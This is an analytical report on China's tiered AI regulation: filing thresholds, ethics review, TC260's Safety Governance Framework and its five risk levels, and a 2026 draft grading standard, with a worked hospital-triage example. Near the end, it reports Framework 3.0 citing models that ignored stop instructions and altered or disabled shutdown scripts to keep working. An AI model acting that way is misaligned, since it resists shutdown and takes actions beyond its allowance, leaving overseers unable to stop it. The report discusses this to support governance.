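That boundary is also unclear. Providers have had to decide for themselves what counts as "sustained emotional interaction", Roeingh notes, and people may confide in a general assistant whatever its maker calls it. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, writing in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal in 2026, also criticize the definitions. They argue, too, that the measures don't properly establish which companies they regulate and use too crude a test for vulnerable users. They would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, take users' mental condition into account, and introduce a risk test in advance. The measures currently put every companion service in the same category.

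### Research, in-house use and exports

The generative AI measures apply to services offered "to the public within the territory" of China, according to Sidley's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 2 also expressly exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and public cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI, as long as they don't offer it to the public in mainland China.

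A university can therefore train a language model for its own experiments without filing, and a bank can give its staff an internal assistant. A developer that sells only to customers abroad is also exempt. The filing duty covers only services offered to the public in China, so even a highly capable model is exempt if it is used only internally.

The companion measures have the same limit. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text, Article 2 covers services for the public within mainland China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the earlier draft excluded companies' in-house use and products for overseas users. The older rules have no comparable list of exempt organisations, but they too apply only to providers of internet information services. In the official text of the deep synthesis rules, for instance, Article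 2 covers the use of the technology to provide such services within China.

The exemption is harder to apply when a developer sells to other businesses. The generative AI measures count organisations that provide a service through an API as providers, so having no app of its own doesn't exempt a company. But a company whose only customers are firms that use the model internally can argue that it offers nothing to the public. The measures also don't mention developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Anyone who turns those weights into a public chatbot clearly has to follow the measures, but it is less certain whether the developer does.

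Other laws still require an exempt organisation to protect personal information, handle important data according to their grade and, in some cases, submit its research for ethics review.

### Ethics review

Ethics rules cover AI research before anyone offers a service. The general measures on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require an institution's ethics committee to review certain projects. For seven kinds of work, outside experts must then review the committee's decision. Three of these concern AI, and the other four are biomedical, such as research that puts human stem cells into animal embryos.

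MIIT and nine other bodies issued trial measures specifically for AI ethics in spring 2026. AI Safety in China gives 2 April as the date of issue, while Han Kun says they took effect in March. They apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do AI research and development. The draft required an ethics committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text drops that condition. Institutions may outsource reviews to service centres, but the same centre can't do both the initial and the expert review of a project.

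Han Kun summarises three types of project that need the second review:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions or health
- algorithmic models that can guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings

"Social consciousness" closely resembles the public-opinion test. The category for autonomous systems is closer to a capability-based tier, because it depends on how much a system can do without a person, but the system must also operate in a sensitive setting. Software that runs a chemical plant on its own would probably qualify, but it is unclear whether a coding agent that works unsupervised for days would.

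The category for social influence may add little for services that reach the public. According to Han Kun, a company that has already filed under the algorithm, deep synthesis or generative AI rules need not repeat the expert review if its filing included an ethics review. The expert review therefore matters most for projects that have not been through filing, such as research models and systems for industrial use. It also relies heavily on the institution's own committee recognising that a project belongs on the list. AI Safety in China reports that two state research institutes plan standards on risk assessment and review procedures, which could make that judgement less dependent on each committee.

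### The national statute and two local regulations

An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research and infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article creates no tiers and gives companies no specific duties. Its main value to regulators is that it gives departmental rules a basis in higher-ranking law.

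The public-opinion test may also soon have a firmer legal basis. In July 2026 the CAC opened a consultation on a full revision of the State Council's regulation on internet information services, which dates from 2000. According to CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the draft would require services with public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity to carry out security assessments. This would raise the duty from departmental rules to an administrative regulation. The draft also has a new part on AI services, which Yicai summarises as covering labels, algorithms and the response to larger AI safety risks. The draft is not in force, and Yicai's summary mentions no risk levels.

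Two local regulations from 2022 use an explicit "high-risk" tier. Shanghai's regulation on the AI industry, in force since October, puts high-risk AI products and services on a list and subjects them to a compliance review, which must consider whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. Providers of medium- and low-risk products only have to make disclosures beforehand, and the authorities step in later if needed. Shenzhen's regulation, which followed in November, calls for advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications, and for disclosure and later monitoring for the rest.

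Both cities' regulations require stricter supervision for higher tiers, as the classified and graded method intends, but neither defines "high risk". Without Shanghai's list, a company can't tell whether its product needs a compliance review. Both regulations are primarily industrial policy, written to attract AI companies, and most of their provisions concern funding, data, computing power and places to try out new products.

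### What became of the promised grades

The CAC and its partner departments do not appear to have issued dedicated grading rules under Article 23 of the algorithm provisions or Article 16 of the generative AI measures. When the CAC published its filing figures in November 2026, it still described a single test, whether a service has public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity, which leads to filing or registration. In a July 2026 Xinhua report on the companion measures, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, named more detailed supervision and supporting standards as the next steps.

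Article 16 allows "guidelines" as well as rules, so regulators could argue that TC260's non-binding Framework, or its draft standard for grading AI applications, partly fulfils the promise. But the draft standard was still out for consultation in July 2026, three years after the promise was made. Departments may also rank providers internally to decide whom to inspect, and Article 23 would allow them to do so without publishing the ranks. A provider would then have no way of knowing its grade or what would change it.

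Article 3 of the draft companion measures repeated the commitment to classified and graded supervision, and 新华网's *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), a state media commentary, describes the final version in the same terms. The measures classify services by separating companions from other chatbots, but they don't grade companion services against each other.

For most public AI services, the system in effect sets a single threshold. Companies can quickly learn that they need to file, and regulators see small services before they grow. The drawback is that a service's formal duties barely change once it crosses the threshold. Officials can examine a national chatbot more closely than a local one, and probably do, but that depends on their discretion and on which risks they choose to look for.

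| Rule and start date | How it sorts | What triggers the extra duty | Extra duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security assessment provisions, November 2018 | Type of online service and its capacity to sway or mobilise people | Launch, major change, marked growth in users, failed safeguards or an official order | Self-assessment and report to the authorities |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions, March 2022 | Five types of algorithm; five grading criteria without levels | Public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity | Filing within ten working days of launch; security assessment |
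| Shanghai AI regulation, October 2022 | High risk, or medium and low risk | A place on the high-risk list | Compliance review |
| Shenzhen AI regulation, November 2022 | High risk, or medium and low risk | High risk, which the regulation does not define | Assessment in advance and risk warnings |
| Deep synthesis provisions, January 2023 | What the technology can generate or alter | Public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity; separately, tools for biometric or nationally sensitive content | Filing and assessment; assessment alone for the listed tools |
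| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Offered to the mainland public or not | Public-opinion or social-mobilisation capacity | Security assessment and filing; local registration for apps that call a filed model |
| Science and technology ethics measures, December 2023 | List of seven kinds of research, three of them on AI | A project on the list | Second review by outside experts |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, January 2026 | No tiers | None | None for companies |
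| AI ethics measures, spring 2026 | Effect on people, social influence, and autonomy in sensitive settings | A project in one of three categories | Second expert review, unless a filing already included ethics review |
| Companion measures, July 2026 | Sustained emotional interaction; age and condition of the user | Launch, major change, 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, or possible security risks | Security assessment and report to the provincial office |

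## The five risk levels of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The CAC's rules provide for grades but don't set them out. TC260 has come closer to doing so, though only in non-binding guidance. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, names five levels of risk and three factors for choosing between them. Version 1.0 only proposed grading AI systems. Version 3.0, from September 2026, keeps the three factors in its opening principles and has an appendix on grading.

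### The 2024 proposal and its missing threshold

When TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, graded AI governance in China was mostly an idea. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024), a law article on tiered governance, said that the concept had begun to take shape but that concrete rules had not yet been designed. It recommended borrowing from the EU AI Act and passing a dedicated AI law.

Most of version 1.0 is a catalogue of risks and countermeasures, and grading comes up later, among the governance measures. In the official English text, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces, TC260 proposes to classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and to set up testing and assessment based on risk levels, but it doesn't name any levels. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) led with the proposed "tiered and category-based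 management system" and quoted a CAC bureau director, Gao Lin, who called the Framework one of the "landmark achievements" of the government's work.

In the same passage, TC260 proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safeguards from design through maintenance.

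TC260 did not set the threshold or make clear what it would measure. "Computing capacity" could mean the computing power used to train a model or the hardware that runs it. The second term is also ambiguous in Chinese, because 推理 can mean either reasoning or inference (running a trained model). A developer reading the passage in 2024 could therefore not have known which of its own measurements to check or whether they were high enough.

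A capability threshold, unlike the public-opinion test in the binding rules, could also cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff. The proposal would create a duty only if the CAC wrote it into a rule with a basis in higher-ranking law, which it hasn't done. TC260 does not appear to have published a figure for the threshold since, and the three grading factors it introduced a year later do not include computing power.

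### Five names for risk

Version 2.0 changed what TC260 proposed to grade. Version 1.0 had introduced the grading of AI systems only as a concept, SESEC explains, while version 2.0 grades the risks, at five levels:

1. low risk
2. moderate risk
3. considerable risk
4. major risk
5. extremely serious risk

The official announcement was modest about this step. In the translation by Geopolitechs, it describes the new version as "exploring risk grading methods".

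The names put the levels in order but don't define where "considerable" ends and "major" begins. Other Chinese scales with similar names do define their boundaries. For example, the State Council's 2007 regulation on workplace accidents has four grades, usually translated as ordinary, relatively large, major and especially major. An accident that kills three to nine people is relatively large, one that kills 10 to 29 is major, and one that kills 30 or more is especially major. The regulation also sets ranges for serious injuries and financial losses, so inspectors who agree on the facts will assign the same grade.

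AI risk is harder to grade this way because the assessor has to grade it before anything has gone wrong. That means estimating how likely deaths are as well as how many there could be. Numerical thresholds could still help a little, such as a minimum number of people a failure would have to affect for the risk to count as major.

### The three factors

The first factor is the application scenario (应用场景), the setting in which a system operates and what it does there. Sheehan and Singer translate it more broadly as the "nature of application". The setting matters because an error that would be minor in a film summary could be dangerous elsewhere. In the risk catalogue in version 3.0, TC260 names industrial production, surgery and transport as settings where a robot that acts on a model's invented facts, or misreads its sensors, could injure people or damage property.

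Level of intelligence (智能化水平) is the factor closest to a measure of capability. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes a year of progress in planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and complex reasoning, and in agents' ability to use tools and work across applications. All of these would be reasonable to measure, but the preface presents them as trends and doesn't arrange them on a scale.

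Knowledge and autonomy also don't always rise together. One model might answer very difficult chemistry questions but have no means of acting on the answers, while another might know little chemistry but have permission to delete files and send payments. An assessor who takes "intelligence" to mean knowledge would rank the first model higher, and one who takes it to mean autonomy would rank the second higher. The interpretation affects which safeguards are chosen, because the first model needs limits on what it explains and the second needs limits on the actions it can take.

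Application scale (应用规模) is how widely a system is used. The measures in the network grading guide, such as the number of users, could also work for AI. But a company with a single account may run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so counting customers would greatly understate the scale of use.

None of the three factors covers safeguards. According to version 3.0, people can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of an open-source model, and the developer can't then repair every copy. A model that loses its safeguards may become much more dangerous while its declared use, abilities and number of users stay the same. The grade may be meant to describe risk before safeguards. Principle 1.2 of version 3.0 supports this reading, because it puts grading before the choice of countermeasures. If so, a developer couldn't earn a lower grade by adding protections, which is strict, but the model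 wouldn't need a new grade whenever someone removed them.

### How the factors combine

Principle 1.2 calls for grading risk by application scenario, level of intelligence, application scale "and other dimensions", and for matching measures to the grade. The Chinese word translated as "and other", 等, can either close a list or leave it open, so there may be more than three factors. The principle doesn't weight or rank them.

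To see why the choice of formula matters, suppose an assessor scores three imaginary systems from 1 to 5 on each factor: a translation app with a hundred million users, an agent that runs experiments in one chemical laboratory, and a homework tutor used in a few hundred schools.

| System | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Highest score | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
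| Translation app | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 | 10 |
| Laboratory agent | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 5 | 20 |
| Homework tutor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 27 |

If the assessor averages the scores, the laboratory agent ranks as the riskiest. If the assessor uses only the highest score, the agent ties with the translation app. If the assessor multiplies the scores, the homework tutor ranks first, because its scores are all middling, with no 1 to lower the product. All three formulas are common in risk management and compatible with principle 1.2.

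Most of the problem here comes from scale. Some harms need only one user, so any formula that lowers the grade when there are few users will understate them. The national standard on data grading avoids a similar problem by giving data the highest grade that any of the possible victims would justify. Applied to AI, such a rule would give the laboratory agent a high grade, but it would give a harmless translation app the same one.

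Neither principle 1.2 nor SESEC's summary of the five levels contains a user count, a test score or an amount of computing power, though such numbers would settle some of these questions. A company trying to follow the Framework in good faith could probably defend two or even three levels for the same product.

In a CCTV News report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, described an evaluation system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. He was talking about safety evaluation in general, but risk levels would presumably be assigned the same way. The arrangement resembles the Multi-Level Protection Scheme for networks, but under that scheme the police can reject an operator's grade. The Framework can't give any agency that power because it is only guidance.

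Third parties would also need better tests, because they currently have limited means of proving a company's grade wrong. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that regular professional testing was still missing and urgently needed, both to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of a model's guardrails.

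### Classes of risk, which have no level of their own

The Framework classifies risks in much more detail than it grades them. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), version 1.0 sorted risks into two classes, those inherent in the technology and those posed by its application. Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, which covers the wider effects of large-scale adoption on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. Geopolitechs counts three classes in version 1.0 as well, probably because that version already listed some of these effects under application.

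In version 3.0, inherent risks (内生) come in four groups:

- models, with risks such as made-up answers and malicious instructions hidden in the input
- algorithms, with risks such as bias and decisions that nobody can explain
- data, with risks such as poisoned training sets, unclear sources and poor synthetic data
- computing facilities and the software environment, with risks such as stolen model weights and faulty components

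The last group also includes supply chain risks. TC260 says that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. A single scale therefore has to cover both this risk to China's AI industry and rather different risks, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

Application risks (应用) arise when people use AI, misuse it, or give it tools. For agents, the entries include excessive permissions, misunderstood goals, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. For robots and other physical systems, they range from deceived sensors to failures that spread through a fleet. A separate group covers AI's effects on cybersecurity. Derivative risks (衍生) concern social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The official English contents list calls this class "secondary" in one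 heading and "derivative" in another, but the Chinese term is the same in both.

A risk's class doesn't determine its level. The entries on inherent risks, agents and robots carry no grade, so a reader can't tell from them whether made-up answers are worse than stolen model weights. This is partly sensible, because made-up answers can't be graded until someone specifies the system. They are a minor nuisance in a bedtime-story generator but a serious danger in a system that suggests drug doses.

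But a real system has many of the listed risks at once. The drug-dose system might be graded "major" for made-up answers, "considerable" for leaks of patient data and "low" for its electricity use. If the hospital's regulator wants a single grade for the whole system, someone has to decide whether to use the grade of the worst risk, and principle 1.2 doesn't address this.

The factors fit derivative risks least well. Suppose a million small companies each install an AI assistant that replaces one clerk. Each installation has a harmless setting, modest abilities and few users, so each would be graded low, yet together they could put a million people out of work. An assessor would have to grade the technology's spread through the economy, which no single company can do.

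A risk's class determines where to look for countermeasures. Section 3 of version 3.0 has one part for each class of risk, and the safety guidelines in section 5 follow the stages of a system's life, from research through deployment and operation to use. A company that has graded its risk as "major" can find advice for its type of risk and its system's stage, but no heading groups measures by grade.

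Chinese researchers have tried to grade the risks themselves. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, call the existing schemes for classifying and grading language-model risks fragmented. They propose a standard "label card" for each risk, which AI and human experts fill in together using real cases. They then use a scoring matrix adapted from DREAD, a method from software security, to sort the main types of risk into high, medium and low. DREAD usually rates how much damage an attack does, how many users it affects, and how easily attackers can discover the weakness, carry out the attack and repeat it. A regulator can use the results to decide which types of risk to address first, but the method treats each type as roughly equally serious wherever it occurs.

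Ranking the risks would reveal more about official thinking than any other part of grading. Sheehan and Singer say a key question is how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. The five levels could have provided an official ranking by placing risks such as political content or weapons knowledge on the scale. But the grading factors describe only a system's setting, intelligence and scale, so the levels don't show how the Party ranks the risks.

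Principle 1.1 of version 3.0 suggests which risks TC260 considers most serious. It calls for timely measures against risks that endanger the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. The first three closely match the rows of the harm matrix used for networks, which has no row for the fourth. But principle 1.1 doesn't connect any of them to a level, and principle 1.2 grades risks by different criteria.

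### What changed between versions

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Place of grading | Proposal among the governance measures | Grading principles with five named levels | Principle 1.2 and Appendix 1 |
| Basis for grading | Features, functions and scenarios of a system | Scenario, level of intelligence, scale | Scenario, level of intelligence, scale |
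| Arrangement of safety guidelines | By type of organisation or user | By stage of the system's life | By stage of the system's life |
| Main additions | First catalogue | Derivative risks, grading | Separate treatment of agents and robots |

Version 2.0 made the larger change to grading. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published in China Daily, described it as a shift from a static list of risks to a method for governing AI over its full life cycle. That description is fair for the guidelines, in which Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures.

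CCTV News stressed grading in its report on version 3.0, but the official announcement, carried by Xinhua, mentions an updated classification of risks and revised countermeasures, not grading. The contents list suggests that the drafters put most of their new effort into agents. In the Chinese text, a new risk management framework for agents takes up nine pages, while the appendix on grading principles takes up three.

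The law scholar Wen Yuheng explained the attention to agents in an interview with CCTV News. He said that since late 2025 models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what an agent does online now has consequences in the physical world. This also affects grading, because a chatbot and an agent may have the same users and the same declared purpose. Their grades can then differ only because of their level of intelligence, which is the grading factor with the least agreed meaning.

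Wen described the principle behind grading as a "dynamic balance". Safety measures should increase when developers find that an innovation carries higher risk, and requirements can be relaxed when the risk is lower. Companies therefore have a reason to care about the exact boundaries between levels, because a lower grade is meant to save them money.

### Who is supposed to fill in the details

Sheehan and Singer describe the grading scheme in version 2.0 as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Both criticisms seem justified. The scheme is high-level because its three factors are broad headings, and bureaucratic because an organisation could fill in all three, arrive at one of the five risk levels, and still not know what to do differently.

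Sheehan and Singer also report that TC260 wanted regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme to their own fields, which suggests that the vagueness is deliberate. A health regulator is better placed than a national committee to decide how many wrong readings make an X-ray system a major risk. The broadcasting regulator made this kind of adaptation for networks when it listed typical systems and gave each a minimum level. National thresholds set too early might have suited banks but made no sense in hospitals.

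This reply is stronger for some factors than for others. Sector regulators know the settings they supervise and can count users or transactions, but they are much less well placed to judge the level of intelligence. A clinic, a brokerage and a farm may all use the same general-purpose model, and its ability to write malicious code is the same in all three. If each regulator assesses that ability separately, they will repeat the same work and may reach different results. More likely, each will concentrate on its own sector's typical failures and leave the model's general abilities for someone else to assess.

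The labels are also harder to compare when each sector adapts them separately. A "major" risk might mean a day's halt in trading in finance, and a few thousand pupils given wrong answers in education. A central authority therefore could not locate the country's worst AI risks just by counting the ones labelled "major". The accident regulation avoids this problem because it counts a death the same way in a mine as in a chemical plant.

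The record on data grading is another reason for caution. Several ministries took years to produce their catalogues of important data, even though a statute required them to. TC260 has no authority over ministries, so a regulator that ignores the Framework's grading principles breaks no rule.

TC260 did not leave everything to the sectors, and released a draft national standard on grading AI applications two months before version 3.0. Because it also kept a grading appendix in the Framework, there are two official approaches, which can give different results for the same product. Putting a far more capable model into an office assistant, for example, counts towards a higher risk level under the Framework but doesn't by itself raise the grade under the draft standard.

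## The 2026 draft standard for grading AI applications

Unlike the Framework's grading principles, TC260's draft grading standard includes a procedure for getting from a description of an AI application to a single grade. Developers and operators classify the application, list its risks, rate how probable and how severe each risk is, and give the whole application the highest risk level they find. The draft is not binding, and the final version will probably be a recommended standard.

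Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, says the draft was issued on 15 July 2026. The deadline for comments is less clear. China Briefing puts it at 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month window unusually long. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, gives the same date.

The year is almost certainly a mistake for 2026. A deadline of 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after the release, and TC260 allowed the same period for a batch of draft national standards that it released on 26 August, according to USITO (2026), which represents American technology companies in China. TC260 allows much less time for its practice guides, which are a lighter kind of document. USITO reports two weeks for a pair of July guides on AI browsers and agents. If the deadline was in 2026, the consultation closed the day before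 TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework, and the drafters are presumably now working through the comments.

### From description to grade

China Briefing's account of the draft implies four steps:

1. Classify the application by its scenario (such as finance, healthcare or education), its task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and its intelligence, meaning how capable and autonomous it is.
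2. Identify its risks with the help of an appendix, which lists them in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
3. Judge how probable each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and derive one of five levels from the two.
4. Apply the highest and strictest result to the application as a whole.

The levels appear to be the Framework's five in a different translation. China Briefing uses "general" instead of "moderate", "relatively serious" instead of "considerable", and "extraordinarily major" instead of "extremely serious".

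The draft's five domains are closer to a list of what gets damaged, whereas the Framework treats a made-up answer as an inherent risk of the model wherever it appears. Under the draft, the same made-up answer could be an information risk if it misleads a reader, and a physical risk if it leads a nurse to give the wrong dose. This makes severity easier to rate, because an assessor can picture a misled reader or a poisoned patient more easily than they can judge how severe "hallucination" is in general.

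The fourth step specifies how to turn several risks into one grade, which the Framework's principle 1.2 leaves open. Taking the highest level prevents a company from hiding one grave risk among several trivial ones, as it could by averaging them. The company also knows where to spend money, since only work on the worst risk can lower the grade. However, an application with ten major risks gets the same grade as an application with one.

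### A triage assistant, graded twice

Suppose an emergency department sees 300 patients a day and installs an AI system that reads their symptoms and vital signs. In the advisory version, the system suggests how urgently each patient needs care, and a doctor decides. In the automatic version, the same system orders treatment, and staff carry out the orders without asking a doctor.

Both versions are used in an emergency department, so the scenario is the same. The task changes from decision support to something much closer to autonomous control. Under the draft, intelligence includes autonomy as well as capability, so the system's intelligence also changes, even though the model has no more medical knowledge than before.

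China Briefing does not reproduce any tables for rating probability and severity, so **the matrix, cut-offs and ratings in this example are illustrative**. Here "rare" means less than once a year, "occasional" means between once a year and once a week, and "frequent" means more than once a week.

| Severity (illustrative) | Rare | Occasional | Frequent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconvenience | Low | Low | Moderate |
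| Harm that staff can put right | Low | Moderate | Considerable |
| Death or lasting injury of a patient | Moderate | Considerable | Major |
| Deaths or injuries on a large scale | Considerable | Major | Extremely serious |

The main physical risk is an error bad enough to kill a patient or cause lasting injury. If the system makes such an error for one patient in 1,000, that is about 110 errors a year among about 110,000 patients. In the advisory version, if doctors catch 95% of them, five or six a year get through, which counts as occasional. Nobody catches them in the automatic version, so about two a week get through, which counts as frequent.

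The assessor then does the same for the other domains. The table gives one sample risk for each.

| Domain and sample risk (all ratings illustrative) | Advises a doctor | Orders treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber systems: an attacker alters the output | Harm that staff can put right, rare: low | Death or lasting injury, rare: moderate |
| Information: patient records leak | Harm that staff can put right, occasional: moderate | The same: moderate |
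| Physical world: a dangerous error gets through | Death or lasting injury, occasional: considerable | Death or lasting injury, frequent: major |
| Cognition and derivative risks: staff lose the skill to judge urgency themselves | Harm that staff can put right, occasional: moderate | Harm that staff can put right, frequent: considerable |
| Ethics: the system underrates the urgency of one group's symptoms | Harm that staff can put right, occasional: moderate | Harm that staff can put right, frequent: considerable |
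| **Whole application** | **Considerable** | **Major** |

The advisory version is graded considerable and the automatic version major. Physical risk alone determines both grades, so neither would change if the hospital encrypted every patient record.

This is a strength of grading applications. Both versions use the same model, so they would get the same grade if only the model were graded, but the automatic version lets through twenty times as many dangerous errors.

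The advisory version's grade also depends heavily on the share of errors that doctors catch, which the hospital may not know. If doctors caught 99.5% of the errors, about one would get through every two years, and the grade would be moderate. If they caught fewer than half, more than one a week would get through, and the grade would be major, the same as for the automatic version. Doctors may well start near the first figure and drift towards the second as they learn to trust the system.

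The grade also depends on whether the operator or the developer counts the errors. A small hospital with 30 patients a day would see a dangerous error get past its doctors about once in two years, so its physical risk is moderate. A developer that has sold the advisory version to 500 of the larger hospitals would count more than 2,700 such errors a year among its customers, which makes the risk major. The draft applies to both developers and operators, so they could follow the same method honestly and reach grades two levels apart. Counting errors per patient instead of per year would remove this difference, but also any effect of scale.

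### Who grades, and when they must do it again

Under the draft, developers and operators grade their own applications. China Briefing mentions no outside body that can reject their grades, whereas the police can reject network grades.

China Briefing also describes reassessment as "dynamic", which makes grading a continuing process with records and triggers. In January 2026 TC260 released a more detailed companion document, a draft practice guide for AI applications in every industry, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). The guide has no legal force, but it covers an application's whole life, from planning to retirement, and places grading at the planning stage.

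Under the general guide, a company should run new safety tests every year and whenever monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a major incident, or a marked change in the application's scenario, level of intelligence or scale of service, the company should test whether its safety design still works. If the design fails, the company has to go back to the planning stage, where grading takes place.

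So a hospital that replaced the model in its triage assistant with a much more capable one would have to run the tests again, which is better than the regrading rule for networks. But if the tests went well, the guide would not clearly require a new grade. The change from advising to ordering would probably count as a marked change of scenario, but the hospital could still pass the tests and keep a grade it had worked out when doctors checked every decision.

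### What a level requires

A grade under the draft standard seems to carry no duties by itself. The standard's title refers only to "methods", and China Briefing treats stricter filing, assessment or licensing for the higher levels as requirements regulators may add later.

The general guide contains the closest thing to a duty that rises with an application's grade. It requires each organisation that builds, deploys or runs the application to be assessed for AI security maturity, meaning how well it manages AI security risks. Each organisation's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's grade. A supplier that falls short must improve or be replaced.

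Assuming both scales count up from one, the advisory triage system would need a developer and a hospital at maturity level 3, and the automatic system would need them at level 4. A developer at level 3 could sell the hospital the advisory version but not the automatic one. This could be a strong incentive for developers, because customers could reject them without waiting for a regulator.

The hospital is one of the organisations that need a level matching the triage system's grade, so if it grades the system higher, it may not be qualified to run it.

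Most of the general guide's other measures depend on what an application does or where it runs, and not on its grade. Its tests are an example:

- Applications that generate content need tests for illegal, misleading and inaccurate output.
- Applications that control physical devices need tests for unplanned collisions, violent shaking and frequent stalling.
- Applications involved in major decisions need tests for whether people can explain the decisions, and whether corrupted input changes them.

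The advisory triage system would fall under major decisions. If the automatic version also controlled an infusion pump, it would need the tests for physical devices as well.

The guide also sets out measures that are the same at every level. Companies have to plan for a person to take over at the press of a button, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown, taking into account the effect on life and property. They must name a person with primary responsibility for safety and keep records of key decisions, such as the choice of model. Where lives are at stake, the guide encourages companies to set up unconditional relief in advance, so that victims of a serious accident get help before anyone settles who was to blame.

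The shutdown plan relies on the system stopping when told to. Version 3.0 of the Framework cites industry reports of individual models that did not stop when a user told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue their task. A hospital would therefore want a switch that the model can't access.

The AI grade doesn't replace the older grades. An appendix to the general guide refers companies to the Multi-Level Protection Scheme for system security and to the national rules on data grading. A hospital with an AI triage system would therefore have a network level for the system, a grade for its patient data and a risk level for the AI application. These can differ. The system might be at network level 3, use data in the general grade and be classed as a major AI risk.

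### How a voluntary standard gains force

As a GB/T standard the draft would be voluntary, but regulators, sector documents and customers could still give it weight.

Regulators could use the draft standard as a benchmark for binding rules. China Briefing lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the interim measures on generative AI among these rules. The penalties come from those rules. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that mishandles personal data can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. If the hospital's triage system leaked patient records, its AI grade would not set the fine, but an inspector might ask why a system graded "major" had the safeguards of one graded "low".

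The law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that companies also follow non-binding documents because doing so earns them credit with consumers and users. That incentive is probably stronger for a company that makes a consumer chatbot than for one that makes a hospital system whose patients never learn its grade.

Under the general guide, organisations should follow the guide itself first and then the document for their own sector. China Briefing mentions TC260's July calls for participants to help draft such documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. 每日新闻摘录 (2026), a news-digest account on Sina, reports in *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* that TC260's working group on AI security met in Shanghai on 18 July, three days after the release of the grading draft. Members discussed six sector documents, covering broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services,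 and voted on moving them to the consultation stage.

The six are technical guidance, so they don't bind anyone either. But the bodies that would use them have helped with the drafting. The general guide's drafters include information centres of the health commission and the education ministry, the broadcasting regulator's research institute, two of the largest state banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's cloud business. The health commission could easily ask hospitals to use a method it has worked on.

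The sector documents could also make grading much more consistent by setting minimum levels, as the broadcasting regulator does for networks. For instance, a health document could require a grade of at least "major" for any system that orders treatment without a doctor's approval. A hospital would then not have to estimate how often its doctors catch mistakes, and a developer could not argue for a lower grade.

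| Document | Stage | Legal form | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading standard | Draft, July 2026 | Probably a recommended national standard | Method for classifying and grading |
| General guide | Draft, January 2026 | TC260 practice guide, no legal force | Safety measures for every stage; matches organisations' maturity to the grade |
| Ethics guide | Draft, April 2026 | TC260 guidance, no legal force | Ethical safety of AI applications |
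| Six sector documents | Vote on consultation, July 2026 | National technical guidance, voluntary | Details for each sector |
| Basic requirements for agent applications | In preparation | Mandatory national standard | Security requirements for AI agents |

TC260 drafted the ethics guide for developers, service providers and users, and as a reference for regulators, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). It set a comment deadline of 26 April, nine days after the date on Lexis China's notice.

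Procurement contracts may make grades binding sooner than any of these documents do. Once a hospital writes a grade into a contract, the supplier has to meet it, whatever the status of the standard. China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises to do this early, which is plausible because a buyer that can't judge an AI system itself will welcome an official scale. Firms that sell compliance services can also support grading. Intermediaries reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for each generative AI filing, and China Briefing expects a finished grading standard to create more work in testing and certification.

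The agent standard in the last row of the table, which the July meeting also discussed, is mandatory, unlike the other documents. It may therefore matter more than all of them combined. If some of its requirements depended on an application's grade, the grade would have legal force for agents. TC260 could instead set the same requirements for every agent and not use grades.

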